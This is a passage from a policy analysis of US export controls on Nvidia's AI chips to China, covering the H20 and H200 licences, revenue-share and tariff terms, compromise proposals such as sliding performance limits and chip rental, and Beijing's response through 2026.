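Designing a new generation of chips costs about the same whether Nvidia sells a thousand of them or a million. A bigger market spreads that cost and leaves more money for the next design, which American companies can then buy first. Huang told Patel that China makes up about 40 percent of the world's technology industry. In the October 2025 interview that Fortune reported, he said he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking it was a good idea for Nvidia's share there to fall from 95 percent to zero.

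Revenue from China pays for extra research only if Nvidia could not have sold the same chips to someone else. Suppose it sells $10 billion of chips in China and spends a tenth of its revenue on research. If the chips would otherwise have gone unsold, the sales support $1 billion of research. If an American cloud company would have bought them at the same price, they support nothing extra. (The H200 is an older chip, so some of those sales probably are additional.)

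The argument also requires Nvidia to be short of money, and it doesn't seem to be. Huang told Patel that when American AI laboratories cannot afford its chips, "we even invest in them". If Nvidia can invest in its customers, it can presumably pay for its own engineers. The argument would matter more in a slump, when a second large market might save research that Nvidia would otherwise cut.

The administration has not treated this revenue as worth protecting either. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that Washington demanded a cut of chipmakers' sales to China, which takes money from the companies whose research the sales are meant to support. The revenue argument applies equally to a sale in China, France or Brazil. China is a large market, but a sale elsewhere brings in the same revenue without giving a rival the chip.

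### Sales denied to Huawei

Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks at the White House, believes American exports slow the technological growth of companies like Huawei by taking revenue from them, Axios reports. Sacks gave the same reason for allowing H20 sales, according to Wccftech, arguing that America could keep its best chips at home and still stop Huawei from having the whole Chinese market.

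If Alibaba buys from Nvidia instead of Huawei, Huawei loses revenue, and it and its manufacturing partners also miss some of the experience that improves chips and software. Each batch of chips helps engineers find out what causes defects and raise the share that work. Customers find faults in the software and write code that other customers can use.

If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, it loses nothing when Nvidia sells more, as the Carnegie Endowment has pointed out. Huang insists that supply is not the problem. He told Patel that Huawei had just had the best year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips, and that Chinese factories have spare capacity. Those factories' 7-nanometre process, a few generations behind TSMC's best, makes chips about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, he said, and China has so much electricity that it can make up for weaker chips by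 using more of them. Patel cited estimates that China can produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. Lutnick's view is closer to Huang's. He said that China is "more than capable of building their own", according to Quartz.

Patel also thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang saw no conflict: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." His answer explains why a Chinese company would buy from Huawei now and switch to Nvidia if it could, but not why better chips wouldn't put China further ahead in AI.

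The substitution argument and the denial argument both depend on how many chips China can make. If it can make plenty, American sales take business from Huawei, and refusing to sell hurts Chinese AI companies fairly little. If it cannot, American sales take little business from Huawei, and refusing to sell hurts those companies much more. The two arguments therefore probably cannot both be strong at the same time.

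Supporters of sales argue that, in the longer run, exports could discourage investment in Chinese chip factories. Investors fund factories years in advance based on the demand they expect, and fewer may do so if they expect to compete with Nvidia. This would work only if Chinese investors believe that Washington will keep allowing sales, and if Beijing does not guarantee customers for Huawei.

In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the US chip export controls a failure that gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50 percent, from nearly 95 percent when Biden took office. By October he put it at zero. American policy accounts for only part of that last fall, since Beijing had by then told Chinese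 technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

Substitution works a little differently in third countries because Huawei has few chips to spare for export. For now, an American sale in Kenya or Saudi Arabia is mostly a way to win customers before Huawei arrives.

### Standards and terms of use

When an American company builds a data centre abroad, Washington can attach conditions to the chips. It can require guards and security checks, limit who rents the computing power, or require an American company to run the site. If the buyer breaks the terms, BIS can refuse the next licence. The host country's engineers also learn American systems, and its regulators may write rules with those systems in mind. In the Action Plan, the White House lists standards as part of the stack it wants to export, and complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial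 recognition and surveillance.

ChinaTalk notes that people on both sides of the H20 dispute share the worry that the United States would have less political influence over countries that relied on Chinese AI companies for models, applications or cloud services. Sullivan supports subsidised American packages for much the same reason.

This argument does not justify selling chips to China, where the Chinese government sets the standards and would not let American officials supervise a data centre. Elsewhere, it holds only if buyers accept American conditions, and they will accept fewer as the alternatives improve. Strict conditions protect American security better but make the Chinese offer look simpler, so the US government has to choose how much control to give up to make each sale.

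Some partners also don't want to depend on any single supplier. *A Deeper Dive*, from ORF America, the American affiliate of an Indian think tank, finds the export plan understandable but warns that "monocultures are risky" and that full-stack exports could crowd out innovation in the countries that buy them.

A buyer can also use American chips without American models. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China has concentrated on spreading cheap open-weight models that are close to the best, partly because the controls left it short of chips. A Malaysian bank could run one of these models on American hardware. Nvidia would keep its sale, but the United States would lose its influence over what the model will and won't answer. Selling chips therefore spreads American standards for data centres more reliably than it spreads American standards for AI.

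### The telecoms precedent, and whether AI chips are different

Sacks cites 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, as a warning. Huawei became the world's largest maker of network equipment with the help of low prices and Chinese state credit. By the time the US government decided that Huawei's equipment was a security risk, there was no large American maker to recommend, and it had to persuade allies to buy from Ericsson in Sweden or Nokia in Finland. Huang went further, telling Patel that policies like export controls had "policied" the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world.

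The precedent shows that removing a supplier is expensive once networks depend on it. But Huang's claim that export controls caused American companies' absence from the market is doubtful. Lucent, once the leading American maker of network equipment, never recovered from the telecoms crash of 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Motorola sold most of its network business to a Nokia joint venture in 2011. Export controls had little to do with either. The history supports Sacks's fear of being absent from a market better than it supports Huang's claim.

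Critics also argue that AI chips are unlike telecoms equipment because they are in short supply. Huawei could win customers from Western companies because it could make as much equipment as those customers wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that there will be no real competition in chip sales for a long time, since everyone is short of compute and China can make only limited numbers of much worse chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, distinguishes AI chips from other industries that China has come to dominate, and rejects Huang's description of China as "nanoseconds behind". Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's best machines, whereas Chinese carmakers could buy the best machine tools in the world.

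Supporters of exports reply that developers are choosing their tools now and will keep using them after the shortage ends, so a company that waits for Huawei to catch up before competing will find that they have already chosen. Patel said that the next few years were the critical ones for AI and that America should use them to get ahead. Huang answered that in that case the world's models should be built on American technology during those years. This is a reasonable point about where the industry will be in 2035, but it doesn't address the risk of a dangerous Chinese model in 2027, and Huang admitted that there was "no guarantee either way".

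Critics add that China will pursue self-reliance whatever America sells, so Nvidia would be supplying customers who will later switch to Chinese chips. Huang called this a "loser attitude". A better answer is that Chinese officials want domestic chips, while companies racing their competitors want the best chips they can get, and each purchase from Nvidia weakens the officials' plan a little. This answer fails if the officials can overrule the companies. By December 2025 Sacks himself was unsure, and said that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

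The underlying disagreement between Huang and his critics is about how much each additional chip matters. Huang told Patel that China already has enough computing power to build the systems Americans worry about, so further sales change little. Patel thinks every additional chip lets China train a somewhat better model or run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Patel has the stronger case on this point. Huang also says that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, and companies rarely pay for something that makes no difference.

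In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), prepared for the Senate hearing, Nvidia's chief executive asked for less and made no request to sell to China. He repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. But Segal's figures suggest that America has five times China's computing power. It could therefore sell China a great many chips and still have more, so even this milder position is far from wanting "as large of a lead as possible".

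## Proposals that combine denial and sales

Huang's position in the Senate leaves a lot of room for compromise, and other people have worked out compromises in more detail.

Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, described the range of opinion after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts in the United States and abroad. At one end is a strategy of control, which would keep the best chips and models within a small group of close allies. At the other is a strategy of diffusion, which would get American technology into foreign markets as fast as possible. Despite its name, the AI diffusion rule was not an example of this strategy. Between them is a strategy of leverage, under which Washington would share AI technology country by country in return for concessions.

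Control means denying technology to much of the world, and diffusion means pursuing market share. Winter-Levy calls these categories crude and notes that a person can favour controls on one technology and oppose them on another. The paper is mostly about countries like Saudi Arabia and India, but in 2025 and 2026, as Trump allowed sales of H20 and then H200 chips, people proposed similar compromises for China.

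### Selling chips below a moving limit

Under Biden, the limit on the chips China could buy stayed fixed or got tighter while American chips improved. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this "freeze-in-place" and contrasts it with a "sliding scale", under which the limit rises over time.

A sliding limit can be set relative to American chips or Chinese ones. Lutnick's "fourth best" limit is set relative to American chips. So is the limit in the administration's reported plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art, which Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) describe in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

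Suppose the best American chip has a performance of 100 in 2026, and a new generation doubles performance every two years. If the permitted chip stays two generations behind, China may buy a chip with a performance of:

100 ÷ 2² = 25

The table projects this forward and adds a limit tied to Chinese progress, which allows sales of chips up to 10 percent better than China's best. China's best chip starts at 20 because McGuire (2025) told a House committee that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's. The assumed rate of Chinese progress, a doubling of performance every four years, is only illustrative, but Huawei does forecast slower improvement for its chips than Nvidia does for its own.

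| Year | Best American chip | Permitted if two generations behind | China's best chip | Permitted if 10 percent better than China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| 2028 | 200 | 50 | 28 | 31 |
| 2030 | 400 | 100 | 40 | 44 |
| 2032 | 800 | 200 | 57 | 62 |
| 2034 | 1,600 | 400 | 80 | 88 |

The two-generation limit rises only when a new generation arrives, so in 2027 it would still be 25. Although China always gets a quarter of the best American performance, the permitted chip goes from 25 percent better than China's own in 2026 to five times better in 2034. The length of the lag also matters a great deal. At this rate of progress, a chip 18 months behind has about 59 percent of the best chip's performance.

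John Moolenaar (2025), the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, urged Lutnick in August 2025 to base the export limit on the performance of Chinese chips instead. American companies could sell China chips only marginally better than the best it could make in commercial quantities. BIS would set the limit from an annual intelligence assessment, using total processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips. MeriTalk describes the limit in one version of the proposal as "up to 110% more powerful" than what adversaries make. Read literally, that would allow chips more than twice as powerful, so it probably means 10 percent more powerful.

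A 10 percent limit would have ruled out the H200, which Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate has 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. If a chip had to pass on every measure, the limit would probably have ruled out the H20 too, because of its fast memory. Patel rates the 910C much lower than they do, at a third to a half of the H200's performance. Officials would have to settle disagreements like this before they could set the limit.

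Limiting the quality of chips also doesn't limit how many are sold. When Trump approved the H200, the Carnegie Endowment argued that the number of chips sold would matter more than the decision to sell them. Moolenaar would cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's, counting both imports and Chinese-made chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest a slightly looser ceiling, at which America would have eight or nine times as much computing power as China. They think the actual ratio is between 9 and 12 to 1. They also think the January 2026 rule, which lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers, is too generous.

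If America has 100 units of computing power, an 8-to-1 ceiling allows China 12.5. If the true ratio is 12 to 1, China has 8.3 units and could import another 4.2. If it is 9 to 1, China has 11.1 and could import only 1.4. Under Moolenaar's ceiling, it could import 1.7 units in the first case and nothing in the second. The uncertainty about China's computing power is about as large as the imports these ceilings would allow. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The effects of a mistake would last several years, because chips stay in use that long.

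The limit on quality rises as Huawei's chips improve, so Nvidia is allowed to sell better chips too. But Huawei's output counts toward the limit on quantity, so Nvidia must sell fewer chips as Huawei makes more. China could therefore push Nvidia out of the Chinese market by building enough chips of its own, which the market-share camp wants to prevent.

Rhodium Group also sees a problem with the quality limit, because relaxing controls as Chinese chips improve would give Beijing one more reason to support its chipmakers. Both proposals count only chips that China makes in commercial quantities. This would stop Beijing from winning concessions with a prototype, but it would not remove that incentive.

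### Renting computing power instead of selling chips

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposes that American cloud companies keep the chips and rent Chinese customers time on them. The US government can't take back a chip once it reaches a Chinese data centre, but a cloud company can check who its customers are, look for links to the Chinese military and cut off access if relations get worse. Nvidia still sells the chips, and a company like Amazon or Microsoft earns rent on them. The idea goes back at least to Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), which objected that the ban on chip sales also hit harmless commercial buyers.

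RAND adds that every contract renewal gives Washington a chance to bargain, while a company that owns its chips replaces them only every three to four years. This argument is less convincing. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power on contracts of five to seven years. Those contracts would come up for renewal less often than a company replaces its own chips.

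Washington could still interrupt a contract, but doing so would probably hurt the United States too. Tan describes the argument that Washington can use a cut-off only once, because Beijing would respond by speeding up the development of its own chip industry. Beijing could also retaliate by restricting exports of magnets, since American weapons makers need them and China makes 93 percent of them.

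A cut-off also can't undo work a customer has already finished. A Chinese developer could train a model on rented chips, download the weights and run the model at home. A large training run may take only about 100 days, so the cloud company would have to notice it and cut off access within that time. The company would easily notice one customer renting the 29,000 H200s needed, but much less easily a customer who used shell companies to rent 2,900 from each of ten providers, although splitting up the work would slow the training.

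Renting may also help American intelligence agencies, which can legally collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States for this reason. The proposal therefore works best in American data centres, although Chinese customers least want to use them.

Moolenaar would also let Chinese customers rent chips, but only chips that qualify for sale to China, and not to train frontier models. The administration has since moved away from RAND's idea with its November 2026 rule on remote access.

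### Selling chips but not the machines that make them

According to the economics blog Noahpinion, there is very little debate about denying China chipmaking equipment, and the whole dispute is about chips. This suggests a compromise in which the United States sells China the chips but tightens controls on the equipment. Ben Thompson argued for this in February 2025 in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery.

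Thompson's main concern was Taiwan. A Chinese invasion would destroy TSMC's factories, so China would have a strong reason not to invade if it relied on them. The chip controls had weakened this deterrent by pushing Chinese companies towards SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, while American AI companies still depended on TSMC. Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let TSMC make chips for Huawei, which would take orders away from SMIC. He would also close the loopholes through which SMIC gets Western equipment.

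He admits that this would "unleash China in terms of AI". But he thinks DeepSeek's success had already cast doubt on whether the United States could cut China off from AI. He also worries that if China expected to fall behind in military AI, it might move against Taiwan sooner.

Rhodium Group points out that Nvidia has a commercial reason to like this combination, because equipment controls hold back its competitor Huawei. McGuire supports equipment controls for a different reason, calling them the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China, but he criticised the decision to sell H200s.

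Thompson's plan works only if Beijing accepts dependence, and it doesn't seem to. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes instructions for Chinese data centres to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and for chip factories to get half their tools domestically. Beijing has reportedly also told AI companies to run finished models on Chinese chips while it considers letting them use H200s for advanced research. American chips would then help Chinese researchers now, while guaranteed orders would fund improvements at Huawei and SMIC.

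A narrower version would allow sales only of chips suited to running models. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that the original controls aimed to stop China from building its own frontier AI, and that blocking chips like the H20 extends them to ordinary economic uses of AI. Those aims do differ, but Rhodium Group thinks that running models at scale may be a more immediate bottleneck for China than training them.

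### How long each control takes to work

A Chinese company might need 6 to 12 months to buy and install a large batch of chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. If the US government refused a sale at the end of 2026, it would therefore start to affect China's new models in about 2028. It would affect the use of existing models sooner, because they are already trained.

Equipment controls take longer to affect AI because a factory must first install a machine, adjust its manufacturing process and build up production, and the buyers of its chips then face the delays above. China has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019, and by about 2023 it was clear that this was limiting SMIC. New equipment controls in 2026 might start to reduce chip production around 2029 or 2030, and affect AI models a year or two later. Controls on advanced memory and chip-design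 software probably take longer than controls on chips but less time than controls on equipment. A ban on servicing equipment could work faster than a ban on sales of new equipment, because it affects machines that Chinese factories already use.

Equipment controls will probably also stay effective longer than chip controls. A company that cannot buy one batch of chips may find another supplier within months, but China may not have its own extreme ultraviolet machines in production until well into the 2030s. The Sinica Podcast discusses a Reuters report of Chinese progress on the technology, and such progress could bring that date forward.

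Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should therefore care mostly about chips, because new equipment controls would come too late, although older ones are already limiting Chinese production. Someone who expects it in 2040 should care more about equipment. Thompson's combination of chip sales and equipment controls makes sense on the longer timeline, but on the shorter one it gives China the computing power it needs before the new controls start to work.

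### Selling to partners who accept security conditions

The remaining compromise is to deny chips to China and sell them widely to everyone else, as long as the buyers protect them. Janet Egan of CNAS (2025) described the aim as a strategy that "protects the frontier while building trusted partnerships around the world".

The diffusion rule was meant to combine denial and sales. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) wanted to fix it. They would add the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, give India a higher cap, and give other countries a clearer way to earn favoured status. These changes would address much of the complaint about second-tier treatment while keeping the rule's conditions.

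They would be stricter about small orders. A smuggler could multiply the diffusion rule's licence-free allowance of about 1,700 chips a year by setting up shell companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would cut it to about 300 and double it each year for three years, to allow for better chips:

300 → 600 → 1,200 → 2,400

By the third year, the allowance would be larger than the one they criticised.

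Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rejected simpler policies. If Washington restricted exports even to close allies, American companies would lose foreign markets, and the Dutch and Japanese might stop helping with equipment controls. If it dropped the restrictions outside China and other embargoed countries, smuggling would continue. Negotiating a separate deal with every country would overwhelm the officials responsible.

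Any system of conditions still requires some negotiation, which can cause expensive delays. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million over its life. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences for its partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company. Washington did gain from the delay, since G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment. But Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government had used the delay as evidence that America was an unreliable partner.

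Winter-Levy also warns that Washington can misjudge its bargaining position. It could give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, or demand so much that the buyer turns to China. Demanding too much is less dangerous while China has few chips to export.

*The Compute Coalition* proposes giving democracies preferential access to chips, under security standards that Washington would negotiate with them. This would steer data centres away from the Gulf, whose governments have close ties to China and where Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. But the Gulf is also the fastest place to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, without accounting for the war, that a data centre in the Emirates took about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 months in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries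 they studied.

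## Whether selling chips keeps China dependent: the H20 and H200 licences

The proposals for selling chips to China all assume that China would buy them. Washington tested this assumption between August 2025 and November 2026, when it licensed first the H20 and then the H200 for sale there. Sacks and Lutnick expected such sales to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and take orders from Huawei. This required Chinese companies to want the chips, Beijing to let them in, and the purchases to replace Huawei's chips instead of adding to them. Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips, at least the better ones, but Beijing kept most of them out.

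### The H20 and the 15 percent share

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. According to Nvidia's (2026) August quarterly report, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. These criteria covered the H20 despite its low total processing performance (TPP).

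Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, an accounting loss, for unsellable H20 stock and orders it could not cancel. It now warns investors that any new product may fall under new controls by the time it is ready. That risk discourages a company from designing another chip for China, even when current rules would allow it.

The US government reversed its policy in July. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 27 August, that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not yet shipped them any H20s. (Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ended in January 2026.) According to a summary of the call by VectorShift, an AI software company, officials expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it.

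Nvidia thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 puts all H20 revenue under the licences at about $60 million, so a 15 percent share would have come to:

0.15 × $60 million = $9 million

Jensen Huang had valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for the year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there, as Fortune (2025) reported.

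Nvidia mostly blames Beijing for the missing sales. Members of Congress had proposed mandatory security features in American chips to stop smuggling. This gave the Chinese government an argument against buying the chips legally, and it publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia said it had none, but the question deterred customers.

Beijing also used competition law against Nvidia. China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, on conditions that Nvidia accepted. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by selling degraded chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia had degraded the chips to comply with American law, so it could not fully satisfy both governments.

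But Beijing's pressure was probably not the only cause. On its November 2025 call, Nvidia also blamed an increasingly competitive Chinese market, according to VectorShift. By Patel's figures, Huawei's 910C was already more powerful than the H20, so supporters of sales can argue that the H20 was a poor test of their position.

Investors seemed to expect Chinese chipmakers to benefit. The day after Nvidia's August call, shares in Cambricon, which designs AI chips, rose 15.7 percent and shares in SMIC rose 10.4 percent, according to Fortune. One day of trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons.

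### Why lawyers doubted that the fee was lawful

Lawyers doubted that the 15 percent share was legal, for two main reasons. The Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its licensing powers, bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state.

In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied the constitutional ban on export taxes to a harbour charge on exporters. The government called the charge a fee for using the harbour, but the court ruled that it was a tax because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on how much the exporter used the harbour. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods, and it pays for no service.

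The government could argue that Nvidia had agreed to the payment voluntarily, or that the constitutional ban does not apply to chips that go from Taiwan to China without entering an American state. The second argument would not apply to the ban on licence fees. Nvidia had the clearest reason to sue, but it needed the government's goodwill to get its licences.

The fee also fits badly with the purpose of a licence. A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip that would help the Chinese military less dangerous, and the government has no national security reason to charge the fee if the chip is safe to sell.

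### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and raise the government's share to 25 percent. A rule in January 2026 put the H200 and similar chips under case-by-case review, provided they fell within limits on total processing performance and memory bandwidth. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He was making the market-share argument, but the conditions came largely from the side that favours denying China the technology.

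The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the conditions in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The main ones are:

| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| Performance | An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip |
| Volume | The total TPP going to China and Macau is less than half the total going to American customers |
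| American supply | The sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users |
| The buyer | The sale breaks no rules on military use, and the buyer has adequate physical security and screens its own customers |
| Remote users | The names, addresses and ownership of any users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| AI services | A buyer that sells AI services will not secretly transfer model weights or give banned users access |

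Half of American sales can be a large number. If American customers had received a million H200s, the limit for China would be:

0.5 × 1,000,000 × 15,832 ≈ 7.9 billion TPP

That is 500,000 chips, ten times what the AI diffusion rule would have allowed Poland or Portugal through 2027. China's limit would exceed Poland's cap under that rule once American customers had received about 100,000 H200s.

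The condition on American supply should have been harder to meet, because in November 2025 Nvidia had told investors that its cloud customers had no spare capacity and that shortages of memory and factory capacity were holding the industry back. An exporter could more easily certify chips it had already made than a new production run. BIS also had to rely heavily on what companies told it about their buyers, although Congress was about to give the agency at least $10 million more to enforce these controls.

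### How the 25 percent payment became an import tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could normally ship it to China without sending it through the United States. Under the testing requirement, each chip had to enter the United States for inspection before going to China, which made it an import as well as an export.

On 14 January 2026, the day after BIS issued its rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The legal basis was Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers two narrow bands of performance:

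- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second

The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, falls in the lower band. AMD's competing MI325X falls in the upper band, and Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips fall in neither.

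The tariff exempts imports for American data centres, research, startups, repairs and several other domestic uses. Mayer Brown points out that this leaves it mainly on chips that will be re-exported. A company that ships H200s through the United States to a German customer would pay it too, because the tariff does not single out China.

A tariff avoids the most obvious legal objections to the 15 percent share, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and BIS charges nothing for the licence. But a challenger could argue that the tariff is an export tax in practice, because the government requires the chips to enter the country and then taxes their entry, and almost all the taxed goods are bound for export. This argument is weaker than the one against the 15 percent share, since the tariff has a published legal basis and the testing serves a separate purpose.

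Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75 percent in the quarter to July 2026. If the H200 earned a similar margin before the tariff, and customs valued it at its sale price, $100 of sales would divide like this:

$100 − $25 (production) − $25 (tariff) = $50

The government would take a third of Nvidia's gross profit, leaving the company $50 instead of $75. The sale would still be very profitable, which helps explain why Nvidia accepted the terms.

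### How China responded

Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing H200s in January, around when the American rule took effect. Officials also reportedly called in Chinese technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary.

Washington began issuing H200 licences in February. By May it had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved imports, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments, following a larger loss on the H20.

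Beijing began to make exceptions in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be under 200,000, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference (running trained models). This account comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

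ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase and wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, outside the mainland.

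Hong Kong did not have enough electricity to run them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so the chips alone would need:

600,000 × 700 watts = 420 megawatts

Cooling and other equipment would add to that. The reported quantities show how little of what Washington allowed had reached the mainland:

| Stage | H200s |
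|---|---|
| Washington's licences | Up to 100,000 for each of about 10 companies |
| Beijing's reported approvals | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 to each of several large companies, plus small indirect shipments |

These figures come mostly from unnamed people and don't fully agree. Nvidia describes the licensed amounts as "small", but the reported figures run as high as a million chips. It is also unclear who owned the stock in Hong Kong. At $30,000 a chip, a plausible price for a large order, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia reported far less in licensed sales, so it had probably not yet counted most of those chips as sold.

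Its licensed sales did grow quickly once Beijing made exceptions. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China came to less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89 billion, or under $890 million. In the next quarter, to 25 October, they reached $2.4 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so China's share was still only:

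2.4 ÷ 107.6 ≈ 2.2 percent

Including the H20, Nvidia's sales totalled at most about $3.4 billion in the periods with published figures. Huang had thought Nvidia could sell $50 billion a year with competitive products, or about $62 billion over fifteen months, so actual sales were roughly a twentieth of that.

### Nvidia's halt in November 2026

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

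Nvidia also assumed no such sales in the forecast that accompanied the announcement. That alone would have been a poor guide to actual sales, because Nvidia had assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its August forecast too, and then sold $2.4 billion of them.

Beijing's restrictions are one possible cause of the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips when others were already piled up in Hong Kong. But those restrictions had been in place all year, and sales had been rising. The timing suggests that politics in Washington also contributed.

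Huang had resigned the week before, facing allegations that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The espionage allegations are unproven and Beijing denies them, but CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) notes that they brought much closer attention to Nvidia's business in China. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia's board set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

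The pressure continued after the halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the export rules and who knew about possible failures. Republican Senator John Kennedy wanted Lutnick to testify about how the Commerce Department had enforced those rules. Even a company with valid licences might prefer to stop shipping while officials ask such questions.

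If Nvidia stopped for these reasons, the halt is not evidence of whether Chinese companies still wanted its chips. Chinese buyers can still learn from it that American supply can end without any change in the licence.

### Did the sales slow Huawei?

Chinese demand for Nvidia chips remained strong. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei offered enough equally good chips.

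ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that can be exported without a licence. At list prices the orders were worth over $35 billion, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in its best quarter. Beijing could still block delivery, but the orders suggest that large Chinese companies would put up with weaker hardware to stay with Nvidia, as would be expected if Huang's lock-in argument is right.

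It is much less clear whether any of this reduced Huawei's sales. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. Those could do the work of about 106,000 to 240,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, going by the comparisons that Phillips-Robins and Tan and Patel gave.

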